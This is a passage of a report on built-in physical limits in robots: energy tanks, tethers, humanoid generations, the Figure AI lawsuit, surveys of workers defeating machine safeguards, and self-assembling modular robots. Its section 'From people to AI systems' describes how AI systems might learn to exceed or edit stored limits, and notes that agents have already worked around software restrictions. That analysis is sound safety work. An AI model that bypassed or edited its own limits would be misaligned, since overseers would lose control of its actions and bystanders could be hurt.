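Control engineers can limit a robot's energy directly with an "energy tank", a running total kept in software. They developed tanks mainly to keep robots stable when touching objects of unknown stiffness, since an arm that feeds energy into a contact can start to bounce or shake. Tanks can also be used to limit energy for safety.

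The designer starts the account at some value T₀, in joules. Many times a second, the controller multiplies force by speed to find the power it is putting into the arm's motion, and subtracts the energy from the account. When it brakes the arm, it can credit some of the energy it removes. At any moment the balance is

T = T₀ + energy recovered by braking − energy put into motion

When T reaches its minimum, the controller scales back or blocks any command that would add energy. If an arm starts at rest and stays at the same height, its kinetic energy therefore can't exceed T₀ plus any energy that a person or another outside force adds. With a budget of 1 J, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg can reach at most √(2 × 1/10), or about 0.45 m/s. The top speed automatically falls as the load gets heavier, which is an advantage over the fixed speed caps of the previous section. A tank doesn't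 limit how quickly the controller uses the energy, so some designs add a separate cap on power.

The tank contains no physical energy, however. The motors draw on a battery or the mains, which can supply far more than 1 J, and only the controller keeps the arm within its energy budget. The tank's energy accounting also depends on accurate measurements of speed and torque, and on T₀ not having been raised. Like a torque limit, an energy tank is therefore a monitored limit only if a separate safety controller enforces it. Research versions often run inside the robot's ordinary control program, so they are only instructions.

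### Robots that recharge themselves

A battery's fixed store of energy is far too large to make a single blow safe. A 500 watt-hour battery stores 1.8 million joules, and the 20 J blow above uses about a thousandth of one percent of that. The battery does limit how long a robot can work and how far it can travel before someone recharges it. If the robot can recharge itself, that limit largely disappears.

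Robots have long been able to recharge themselves. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" that steered toward a lit hutch containing a charger when their batteries ran low. In the 1960s engineers at Johns Hopkins University built a machine, nicknamed the Beast, that wandered the corridors of their laboratory, felt along the walls for sockets and plugged itself in. In 2009 the PR2, a robot built by the Californian company Willow Garage, opened doors in an unmodified office building and plugged itself into standard sockets. Many robot vacuum cleaners now routinely return to their docks to recharge.

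A robot that plugs in to charge must still stay in one place while it does so. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its humanoid Walker S2 changing its own battery. The robot carries two batteries, so it can stay switched on while it removes a spent one, puts it in a charging station and fits a fresh one. UBTech said a swap takes about three minutes. Press reports at the launch said the robot could walk for two hours or stand for four, and that a battery charged in 90 minutes. On those figures, a battery recharges before a walking robot drains its replacement, so a robot with enough spares would have little reason to stop for lack of energy.

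UBTech presented the battery swap as a way to keep robots working around the clock, which suggests that it saw the short running time as a shortcoming, not a safety measure. A swap leaves each battery's capacity unchanged, but the total energy the robot can use over a week depends on the charging station, the stock of spares and whoever pays for the electricity.

These robots also differ in how easily people could cut off their power. The Walker S2 needs batteries that fit and a station to charge them, so an operator can cut off its power in one place. An operator would have to control sockets throughout the building to cut off a robot that can use any wall socket, or keep the robot from reaching them.

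### Tethers

A tether is a cable that ties a robot to a fixed point and often supplies power as well. A tethered drone, for example, usually carries a camera or a radio relay and hovers above a ground station that lets out and winds in the cable. The cable removes the battery's limit on flying time but restricts how far the drone can go. The French manufacturer Elistair rates its Orion 2 for 24 hours of flight at heights of up to 100 m, whereas most drones of similar size drain their batteries in under an hour.

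American law recognises the second effect. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 directs the Federal Aviation Administration to permit public agencies, such as fire departments, to fly small tethered drones below 150 feet (46 m), subject to certain conditions. The drone may weigh no more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg). Its cable must supply power continuously and be taut, strong enough for the load and unlikely to come loose. The ground station must be able to control and retrieve the drone by handling the cable. Like Japan's 80 W exemption, the act gives easier treatment to machines with a stated physical limit, but it also specifies the hardware that must keep the limit in force.

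As long as the cable and its anchor hold, a drone on a 100 m cable stays within 100 m of the anchor, whatever its software does. It can still fall on someone within that range. If the ground station is on a truck, the area the drone can reach moves with the truck. Cutting the ground power may not bring the drone down at once, because many models carry a backup battery for an emergency landing. If the cable breaks, the drone can fly free for a short time on the same battery.

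### Parts and surroundings

The limits on motor power and battery capacity depend on the robot's own parts. Software changes can't raise them, apart from the short bursts of extra power that some drives allow, but fitting a bigger motor or battery can. Once a robot can recharge itself, its working time depends on its surroundings. A tether depends on both the robot and its surroundings, since the cable has to stay attached to the robot and the anchor has to stay in place. An energy tank depends only on the controller.

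Limits in a robot's surroundings are easier to lose in one respect, because a person can undo them without touching the robot, for example by leaving a door open or moving a tether's anchor. But they can also apply to a successor that the robot helps to build. An 80 W motor limits only the robot that contains it, whereas a locked charging room limits every robot that has to charge there, including models not yet designed.

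## Humanoid robots and their successive generations

Makers of humanoid robots release a new model every year or two under heavy commercial pressure, so their products give some idea of which limits human designers keep from one model to the next. Figure AI, a Californian startup, introduced its second model, Figure 02, in August 2024 and its third in October 2025. By the end of September 2026 it was scrapping the Figure 02 fleet and working on a fourth model, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026). China alone has more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total, according to a Chinese government count reported in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

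### Why cutting the power is not enough

When something goes wrong with a robot arm bolted to the floor, the simplest remedy is to cut its power. The brakes in its joints lock and the arm stays where it is. This protection needs almost no software, so it works even when the software has failed.

A two-legged robot stands on a small area, so its controller has to keep moving the joints to keep its body balanced over its feet. If the robot loses power, it falls. Locking the joints does not help much, because a rigid robot that is already leaning will still topple.

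A rough calculation shows how hard it can land. Treat the robot as a uniform pole of mass *m* and height *L* that tips over without sliding. Its centre of mass drops by *L*/2, so the fall releases *mgL*/2 of energy, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and the top of the pole reaches the floor at √(3*gL*). For a robot 1.7 m tall weighing 70 kg, that is about 580 J and 7 m/s. The blow from a moving arm in the previous section carried 20 J. A 30 kg robot of the same height releases only 250 J, but its head comes down just as fast. (A real robot usually buckles at the knees and hips, which makes the landing softer.)

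Designers therefore prefer a controlled stop, in which the robot takes a step if it needs to, squats or sits down, and only then switches off. That takes a second or two, during which the battery, the balance sensors and the walking software must all keep working. The emergency stop then depends on some of the parts whose failure might have made it necessary, and replacing the walking software may also change the emergency stop. Because a humanoid needs power to balance, one that changes its own battery has to stay powered throughout the swap.

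In *AI can’t outrun a humanoid’s hardware*, Friedrich (2026) argues that fault detection and safe stopping are easier to accommodate if engineers design them in from the start. Friedrich works for a company that sells chips for robot joints, but the point is hard to dispute for a machine that has to hold a posture to stay safe. A wide, heavy wheeled base would avoid most of the problem, but the robot couldn't climb stairs. For now, the buyer carries much of the risk. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) notes that companies using two-legged robots have to accept possible injuries and damage from falls.

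### How weak a walking robot can be

A designer can't make a walking robot as weak as Class I, the weakest class of industrial arm, because its legs have to hold it up. Suppose a 70 kg robot stands on one bent leg, with the 60 kg above the knee acting 20 cm behind the joint. The knee motor must supply 60 × 9.8 × 0.2, or about 118 N·m, to keep the robot still. If the robot lifts that leg and kicks, the same torque at the end of a 45 cm shin pushes with about 260 N, five times the 50 N that Class I allows. A 30 kg robot of the same height and proportions would push with about 110 N, more than twice the limit.

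A humanoid also has to be able to move its legs fast. A robot that stumbles may have to move a foot half a metre in 0.3 seconds to catch itself, an average of 1.7 m/s, whereas a Class I arm may not exceed 0.25 m/s. Capping leg speed at that level would make falls more likely. Arms don't carry the body, so a maker could fit weak arms to strong legs, but makers want to sell robots that carry boxes, and carrying a 20 kg box takes about 200 N.

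By contrast, makers want low weight anyway. An industrial arm can leave its motor drives in a cabinet, while a humanoid with 30 or more joints has to carry everything, and Friedrich points out that every gram adds to the energy needed to move it. In wiring, one of his examples, raising the supply from 12 to 48 volts cuts the current to a quarter for the same power and the losses in a given wire to a sixteenth, so designers can use thinner, lighter copper. Bystanders also benefit from the lower weight, though designers don't make the change to protect them.

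### Three product lines

The makers' own figures, as published when the robots were on show or on sale, give a mixed picture.

| Maker | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | Figure 02 (2024): 70 kg, carries 20 kg, walks at 1.2 m/s | Figure 03 (2025): 61 kg, carries 20 kg, walks at 1.2 m/s |
| 1X | NEO Beta (2024): 30 kg, carries 20 kg | NEO (2025): 30 kg, carries 25 kg, lifts 70 kg |
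| Unitree | H1 (2023): 47 kg, peak knee torque 360 N·m | H2 (2025): 70 kg, peak leg torque 360 N·m |

NEO, a home robot sold by the Norwegian-American company 1X, has the clearest deliberate limits. 1X advertises its low weight, soft polymer body and tendon drive as safety features. In a tendon drive, motors pull on cables that move the joints, much as muscles do, and 1X combines this with little gearing. This makes collisions safer because a gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio. A person struck by the arm feels the rotor's inertia multiplied by 10,000 at a ratio of 100 to 1, but only by 100 at 10 to 1.

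Between the two versions of NEO, the weight stayed at 30 kg while the load it could carry rose by a quarter. So 1X kept the limits it had chosen and made the robot stronger, since it had apparently never meant to limit strength. Lifting 70 kg takes nearly 700 N of force, and a soft build does little to limit a sustained push that strong.

Figure also built deliberate protection into its third model, covering it in soft textiles instead of hard machined parts and putting foam where a joint could pinch someone. At the same launch, Figure said that the new actuators could move twice as fast, and presented this as an advantage for commercial work. If the arms became lighter in proportion to the whole robot, an arm swinging at twice the old speed would carry about three and a half times as much energy. Figure may well hold its robots to lower speeds near people, but that limit would be in software,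 and the body would still be more capable than the previous model's. The walking speed in Figure's specifications has stayed at 1.2 m/s since its first model, though the company has not presented this as a safety limit.

Deliberate limits are hard to find in robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. Its larger humanoid became about 50% heavier between the H1 and the H2, while its peak leg torque stayed the same. On its product pages, Unitree warns that the robots are powerful and asks users to keep a safe distance. Such warnings are the last and weakest of ISO 12100's three steps for reducing risk.

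When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021, he said that people would be able to outrun it and most likely overpower it, and he described this as a physical property of the machine. The planned top speed was 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s). By December 2023 Tesla was advertising a second generation that weighed 10 kg less than its predecessor and walked 30 percent faster. This doesn't show that Tesla dropped the speed limit, since the early prototypes walked slowly. But makers advertise gains in speed when they announce a new generation, and a promise made in a talk doesn't bind the engineers who design later models.

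Software also has generations, and they change faster than the hardware. To scrap its old fleet, Figure trained a new AI model in simulation, based on the movements of stunt performers, so that the robots could jump accurately into a bucket of molten steel at a Finnish foundry. The robots had left the factory long before anyone thought of this. Their motors were already strong enough for the jump, and the new software enabled them to make it. An inherent limit on leg power would have ruled out such a jump in advance, but it might also have prevented the robots from walking upstairs.

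### From two and a half hours to fifty minutes

The most striking change between generations was in running speed. In 2026 a humanoid finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, down from over two and a half hours in 2025 and almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Barez (2026) adds in *AI robots can go rogue* that the 2026 runner had a pre-mapped course, its own lane and a support crew.

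Over 21.1 km, those times correspond to average speeds of about 7.0 m/s in 2026 and less than 2.4 m/s in 2025. At equal mass, the faster robot carries about nine times as much kinetic energy. The 2025 robots were slow because their teams could not yet make them run faster. Nobody had capped their speed to protect the crowd, so engineers did not remove a safeguard by making the robots faster, although it may look that way to a bystander.

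The race is still a good reason not to count a robot's shortcoming as protection. An organiser who put up only a light barrier in 2025 because the robots could barely outpace a jogger would have needed a stronger one a year later.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed public claims about how a humanoid robot company handles safety work come from a lawsuit and have not yet been tested in court. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Gruendel had started in October 2024 and lost the job on 2 September 2025.

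The claims about force concern Figure 02. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the filing's account of an impact test in July 2025, in which the robot allegedly moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force of the pain threshold. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The pain threshold differs several-fold between parts of the body, so the twentyfold figure can't be converted to a single value in newtons. Gruendel also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door.

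Other claims are about safety work that Figure allegedly dropped:

- Gruendel says that executives approved a safety plan, showed a version of it to investors and then cut it back.
- Figure allegedly began work on an emergency stop for the robots that employees worked beside, then largely abandoned it. According to Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the company also gave up certifying the emergency stop.
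- The chief engineer allegedly had a safety feature removed from Figure 02 because of how it looked, a claim described by Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel's side points to a pay rise and a favourable review in the same summer.

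The case seems to be unresolved. *Leader spotlight* (2026), Modern Robotics & A.I.'s early December 2026 profile of Figure's chief executive, still lists the lawsuit among matters involving the company, and there appear to be no news reports of a ruling, settlement or trial date.

Even a verdict may not settle how dangerous the robot was. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, explains that the claims are for retaliation and wrongful termination. California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. It also presumes retaliation if the employer fires them within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, although the employer can rebut this. Either Gruendel or Figure could therefore win without the court deciding whether the skull calculation was correct.

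If the allegations are true, Figure 02 was strong enough to kill, and the safety of the people around it depended on its software and on their distance from it. In this account, people rather than robots removed the limits, for reasons of speed, money and appearance. A single engineer's design decision allegedly removed a protection built into the body itself, the kind that should be hardest to lose.

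Commercial pressure can also give makers a reason to keep safety features, at least those that customers can see or check. Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety Study AI Innovation Center* (2025), which covered cobots, mobile manipulators and humanoids, found that safety was the top concern in deploying robots.

### The missing standards

ISO 10218 requires designers of industrial arms to consider force and speed again for each new model. Humanoids have no equivalent standard yet. ISO's original proposal for a new one listed the gaps in the existing rules: those for driverless trucks exclude balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't cover factories.

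The ISO 25785-1 standard is meant to close these gaps. Work on it began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes the scope as industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing machines. The standard excludes robots in homes and public places, as well as robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. A second part, on complete installations, is to follow.

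A robot like NEO would come under ISO 13482 instead. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a replacement that bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people and covers the reliability of safety functions in more detail.

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for European buyers, reported that in September 2026 ISO 25785-1 had no publication date and the new ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval. Neither seems to have been published since. European standards bodies started a project in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, will probably apply before the standard is ready. Le Fil Robotique also warns buyers that the same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line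 and in a service job. Moving an unmodified robot to another workplace could therefore change which limits it has to meet.

China's industry ministry published a draft in August 2026 that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including standards for safety governance, capability grading and unique robot identifiers. By 2028, several more generations of humanoids will be on the market. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, well before the rules are ready.

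Until then, the maker largely decides whether a limit reappears in the next model. A published standard would help most with limits on force and speed, which reduce performance.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, meaning collision avoidance using cameras and other sensors, compliant mechanisms, and control that copes with hardware failures and falls. Fewer studies dealt with standards, with ethical and social questions, or with cybersecurity and software robustness, even though collision avoidance relies on software. None of the review's four themes is specifically about robots that change themselves.

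## Safety devices and speed limits that people remove

The Figure AI lawsuit concerns one disputed case of people removing a robot's protections. Factory machines, mopeds and drones give much broader evidence of what happens to built-in limits when people can remove them and gain by doing so. None of these machines modifies itself, so the evidence bears only indirectly on self-modification.

### The German survey of defeated safeguards

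Safeguards are the second of ISO 12100's three steps, after inherently safe design. A typical safeguard is a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. German accident investigators kept finding that workers had deliberately disabled such devices, which engineers call "defeating" them, but the accident statistics did not record this. In September 2003 HVBG, the federation of industrial accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, began a two-year project to find out how common defeating was. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the results.

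*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) draws on two questionnaires, because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms, far too many to inspect. The short questionnaire asked people on safety courses and the insurers' own inspectors what share of safeguards they thought was defeated. It received 940 replies, about 65 percent of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. The average estimate was just under 37 percent, with 14 percent permanently defeated and 23 percent temporarily.

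The well-known figure of 37 percent is an average of estimates, though people often cite it as a count. The company safety specialists, who knew their own plants best, estimated just under a third, but they may have been reluctant to think badly of their own firms.

Inspectors filled in the longer questionnaire on factory visits whenever they found a defeated safeguard or an employee pointed one out. Because all 202 cases involved a defeated safeguard, they cannot be used to estimate how often safeguards are defeated. They are better evidence of why people defeat them, since the inspectors could ask the operator at the machine. Apfeld and colleagues warn that visible tampering is probably overrepresented compared with changes to software.

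### Why workers did it

Of the reasons given in the short questionnaire, 43 percent concerned time. Faster work made up 22 percent of all answers, pressure to perform 14 percent and higher output 7 percent. Convenience was also a common answer. Safeguards on the machines often blocked the operator's view or slowed the work.

Some workers had little choice, because 30 to 40 percent of the machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setup offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. In 69 percent of cases where someone had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, the safeguard stayed defeated when the machine went back to automatic running.

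On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the added danger from tampering at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines, though tampering may not have caused all of them. The team's psychologists explained the operators' view as a result of learning. Workers benefit from a defeated safeguard every day and almost never see it cause harm, so they come to believe the machine is safe.

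Firms tolerated the tampering in nearly 60 percent of the cases, and in about 14 percent operators said they were expected to do it. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer that it could be done.

### The follow-up survey

DGUV's research institute, IFA, ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022. DGUV published the results in February 2024 in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated on average that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, 10 percent permanently and the rest temporarily.

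This is lower than the earlier 37 percent, but the first survey measured the share of safeguards defeated and the second measured the share of machines affected. A machine with five safeguards counts as affected if only one is defeated, so the share of machines will usually be higher than the share of safeguards. That would make the improvement larger than it looks. However, the first survey covered only metalworking, and the second survey's figure for the wood and metal industries was 39.6 percent of machines. Of the respondents, 57 percent thought defeating had become rarer over the previous decade, and 19 percent thought it had become more common. Some decline is plausible, but the two surveys can't establish its size.

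The reasons had changed little. Respondents most often named fault-finding, setting up and repair as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards. Just over half knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the practice. In firms where managers tolerated it, 33 percent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere, and respondents from those firms were twice as likely to report a resulting accident. The same people supplied all these answers, so a pessimistic respondent may have pushed up several figures at once. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news report on the survey, says about 10,000 injuries a year are attributed to defeated safeguards.

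About 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors, and 32 percent said so of fixed guards, such as fences. Only 15 percent said so of light barriers and similar devices, which DGUV thinks get in the way less. The 2006 study found much the same pattern. A fence is simpler and sturdier than a light barrier and needs no electronics, yet people apparently defeat fences more often because fences get in their way more.

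### Mopeds and scooters

Fences and light barriers keep people away from a machine without making it weaker. A moped's speed cap is more like the physical limits on robots because it restricts what the vehicle can do, and on many models at least part of the cap is built into the engine and transmission.

In a project for the German insurers' accident research department, Kühn, Lang and colleagues (2013), in *Unfälle mit leichten, motorisierten Zweirädern*, joined police checks in Saarland and put 105 light two-wheelers on a mobile test bench. Of those designed for at most 25 km/h, 72 percent exceeded their limit, compared with 32 percent of those designed for 45 or 50 km/h. These measurements are more reliable than the factory estimates, although police may stop suspicious vehicles more often and a small excess need not mean tampering. The difference between the classes suggests that people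 have more reason to remove a tighter cap, but the two classes may also attract different riders.

Austrian police found that half the mopeds they checked had been altered to exceed 45 km/h, according to *TUNE-IT?*, a research summary from Austria's transport ministry (BMK). Many reached 80 to 100 km/h, which gives a moped three to five times the kinetic energy it has at 45 km/h. The tyres, brakes and chassis are often not built for such speeds, much as the controls of a Class I robot arm would not suit stronger motors. Most of the riders' parents knew about the alterations, and about three quarters knowingly accepted that their children were breaking the law.

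In *On a collision course* (2023), Unkuri, Salminen and colleagues studied fatal accidents among Finnish riders aged 10 to 24 between 2008 and 2019. Of the 50 mopeds involved, 28 were illegally tuned. This proportion describes only mopeds in fatal accidents, and it doesn't prove that the tuning caused the crashes.

The rental company, not the rider, controls the speed setting on a rental e-scooter. The review *Electric Scooter and Electric Bicycle Injuries in Children and Adolescents* reports that injuries in Helsinki fell from 19 to 9 per 100,000 rides after restrictions on speed and night-time use. According to the review, the cause is unsettled because other things changed at the same time. Still, a limit is easier to keep in place when the person who would want to remove it has no access to it.

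### A limit its own maker withdrew

The company that controls a limit can also decide to drop it. In 2013 DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, introduced a system that compared a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) reported that a DJI drone would warn its user near such an area and would not enter it.

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped automatically blocking its drones from flying in no-fly zones in the United States. The zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot gets an alert but can fly on (DJI, 2025). DJI had made similar changes in the UK and several EU countries from January 2024. The pilot's legal duties stayed the same, and DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) described the change as placing full responsibility on operators.

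DJI's reasons resemble those of the factory workers. A pilot who already had official permission to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. DJI wrote that this delayed commercial pilots and rescue services, that its map did not always match the official one, and that regulators had never required such blocks, choosing instead measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity. DJI also said there was no evidence of increased risk in the EU, but gave no figures.

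DJI's geofencing system stopped drones from crossing set boundaries, which is hard to reconcile with the company's current claim that the system was always educational and never meant for enforcement. In ISO 12100's terms, DJI replaced a protective measure with a warning. It did so through an app update, so drones customers already owned lost the limit without any hardware change. A physical limit, such as a short cable or a small battery, would have been much harder to remove from drones already in use.

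### Removing the reason to tamper

To some extent, safety engineers respond to such findings with stronger locks. Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks such as the door switch above, designers should choose and fit these devices in ways that prevent bypassing. But Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020) note in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* that bypassing remains common despite such standards. Stronger locks make tampering harder but don't remove the worker's reason for doing it.

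IFA's main advice is therefore to remove the reason for bypassing safeguards, which applies the logic of ISO 12100 to the safeguard itself. In a text reproduced by Certifico, an Italian machine-safety site, the institute argues that bypassing will stop completely only if tampering brings no advantage, and it offers designers a matrix for rating the incentive on a given machine. If a lathe operator defeats a door switch to watch the cut, for example, a better window or a slow mode designed for watching would let the operator see it with the switch still working. In the 2006 study, 11 percent of operators wanted a better view and 8 percent wanted a new operating mode. Lüken and colleagues also recommended consulting operators before a firm buys a machine.

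The other part of the remedy is to make interference evident. In the 2006 study, people could quickly reverse about 90 percent of the tampering, so a machine might be intact during any inspection. About 5 percent of operators did not know that their machine had a defeated safeguard. In the later survey, 72 percent of respondents said that "intelligent safeguards" would help, more than chose any other answer. These include controls that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. The checksums that ISO 10218 now requires for robot safety settings also help reveal changes, and EU law will require records of some kinds of interference.

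French inspection centres have begun to measure the top speed of mopeds, according to The Connexion's *New French vehicle tests target modified scooters and mopeds*. A moped that exceeds 45 km/h fails, whatever its owner did to it, and the owner has to restore it before a second inspection. Measuring the speed directly catches alterations that the inspector has never seen before, though an owner could still alter the moped again after passing.

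### From people to AI systems

Some of this evidence applies directly to robots. A factory robot is a machine with safeguards, and its operators and managers have the same reasons to defeat them as people who run a lathe. A person may therefore remove a physical limit before the robot's own software could.

Many of the human motives for removing a limit would not apply to an AI system, because a control program does not get bored, show off to friends or enjoy speed. But the most common motive in the factories was that safeguards slowed down work on which people were judged, and an AI system trained or instructed to finish tasks quickly could have a similar reason to remove a limit. AI agents have already worked around restrictions in software. The psychologists' account of learning may also apply. If a system learns from the results of its actions, and exceeding a limit nearly always brings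 a benefit while accidents are rare, it may learn to exceed the limit, much as the operators did. This is an argument from similarity, however, and the 37 percent figure can't serve as an estimate for AI systems.

Workers and AI systems differ even more in access than in motive. A worker stands beside the machine with tools, so a bolted fence offers limited protection. Most AI systems can't unbolt anything, but they may be able to write to files and settings. A stored threshold may therefore be easier for them to defeat than a steel guard, which reverses the order in the German surveys. An inherent limit would then be more secure against an AI system than against a person, at least until the system can use a capable body or persuade a human to remove the limit.

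Engineers also have less information when they try to remove an AI system's incentive to bypass a limit. They can ask a lathe operator why the guard door is a nuisance and then fix the problem. An AI system's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, and a general-purpose system may meet tasks that conflict with a limit in ways nobody foresaw. But unlike factory inspectors, developers can run the same system through thousands of simulated tasks and see when it exceeds a limit. On a working robot, they have to keep the record of any interference with the limit where the system can't edit it.

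## Robots that alter their own bodies

Most AI systems can't unbolt a guard or fit a stronger part, but a few laboratory robots have added, removed or grown parts of their own bodies. Their designers wanted machines that could repair themselves and adapt to new tasks, and none set out to test a safety limit. The experiments are therefore evidence of which changes are possible, what a robot gains from them and how much human help the changes require.

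Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, distinguish two ways a robot's hardware can change. In reconfiguration, a robot rearranges or swaps parts within a design set by people. In transformation, the design itself changes, for example from a fish-like body to a mammal-like one. They consider transformation largely unrealized, because a fundamentally new design may take a long time to develop, make and validate. The robots in this section all stayed within designs set by people. Their designers could in principle have checked every part beforehand, though not every arrangement.

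### Growing from identical modules

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University built robots from a single kind of module, the Truss Link (*Robot metabolism*, 2025). The link is a 280 g bar that two small linear motors can lengthen from 28 cm to 43 cm and shorten again. Each tip holds a magnetic ball that turns freely, so two tips snap together at almost any angle. A link detaches by retracting fully, which draws its magnets back inside their shells. The magnetic construction toy Geomag inspired the design, according to Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*.

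In the main experiment, six links started on a carpeted course 3.9 m long. Three joined into a flat triangle and three into a flat three-pointed star. These two shapes then connected to form a flat diamond with a tail, which crawled off a ledge, leaned against a weighted cylinder and folded up until its tail met its tip. The result was a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces and one link along each of its six edges. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and swung it inside itself to use as a walking stick.

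Each stage added an ability. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, while a triangle can steer around obstacles. The diamond can get over a ledge 25 mm high, and the tetrahedron can topple itself onto obstacles that the flat shapes couldn't climb.

With the walking stick, the robot moved 66.5 percent faster down a 10-degree slope, at about 3.0 mm/s instead of 1.8. The gain came entirely from quicker steps. The robot took a step every 16 seconds, compared with every 36 for the plain tetrahedron, but covered less ground per step, 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27. Its progress also became much less steady, because it tended to turn away from the slope. The standard deviation of its progress per step was about three-quarters of the average, compared with about 2 percent for the plain tetrahedron.

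### The operator at the keyboard

In all the physical experiments, a person controlled the links from a keyboard. The operator selected links with the number keys and extended or retracted them with the arrow keys, or ran movement scripts the team had already written. The links had no cameras or touch sensors, so the operator had to watch where the links were.

No outside machine lifted or joined the robots' parts, so Columbia Engineering's description of them as improving themselves is fair as far as the mechanics go. But people made the decisions. They chose the sequence of shapes and built the course to suit it. Folding into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. Over 37 attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet, while the operator learned to balance the loose tail. The first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment.

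Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 20-minute simulations, in which the links received random commands, to estimate how often the shapes would form by chance. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3 percent of the runs, partly because the starting positions were chosen to match the physical experiment. The tetrahedron never formed. They still conclude that links acting at random could grow, given enough time, because the operator had managed the fold on the real course. This is weak support, since the operator was aiming for the tetrahedron and had practised.

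### What the modules cap

The Columbia robots had no built-in limit to protect people, and at 2 kg and 3 mm/s they posed little danger. The experiment shows that a robot can gain parts and abilities under an operator's control, but it doesn't test whether a safety limit would survive those changes.

Two built-in features come closer to being deliberate limits, but both protect the robot. The magnetic joints give way in a fall, so the links separate instead of breaking. In tests on a 30 cm ledge, the operator sometimes rejoined the scattered links, but several attempts failed. The links can also detach themselves when their batteries run low, so a dead link doesn't hold back the rest. In one trial, a tetrahedron dropped a link with a low battery that it had been using as a walking stick, then picked up a replacement.

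The modules do limit some forces, whatever shape they form. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, reports that two connectors separate at a pull of about 13.7 N, which is about the weight of five links. A tetrahedron has six links, so it is too heavy to hang from a single joint.

In another experiment, the operator worked around the magnet's weakness. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform and reached down through a slot to lift a flat shape, which could then fold into a second tetrahedron. The magnet was no stronger than before and could not hold the full weight, so the lifting link rested against the edge of the slot, which carried the rest. With the final set-up, the team made three tetrahedra in ten attempts, a small step toward robots that build copies of themselves.

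The magnets limit pulling more than pushing, because a push presses the connectors together. How hard a link can push depends mainly on its motors, which have a gear ratio of 210 to 1 that reduces speed to increase force. Adding links doesn't make any one motor stronger, but several links can push side by side.

A limit on each link does not limit the whole robot. Every new link has the same magnets and motors as the others, so it inherits their limits, but the robot's total mass and stored energy grow with each link added. A robot of 36 links would weigh just over 10 kg, the Class I limit for the moving parts of industrial arms, and its batteries would hold about 100 watt-hours. To keep such a robot light, a designer would have to limit the number of links as well as the weight of each one.

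The joints set a rough upper limit on size. As more links meet at one point, the load grows faster than the holding force, and Wyder and colleagues found that structures with more than four connectors at a point were more likely to fail. In this report's terms, however, that limit is a shortcoming. The team attributes limits on the links' strength, weight and stretch to the available motors, and hopes eventually to build robots from millions of microscopic modules.

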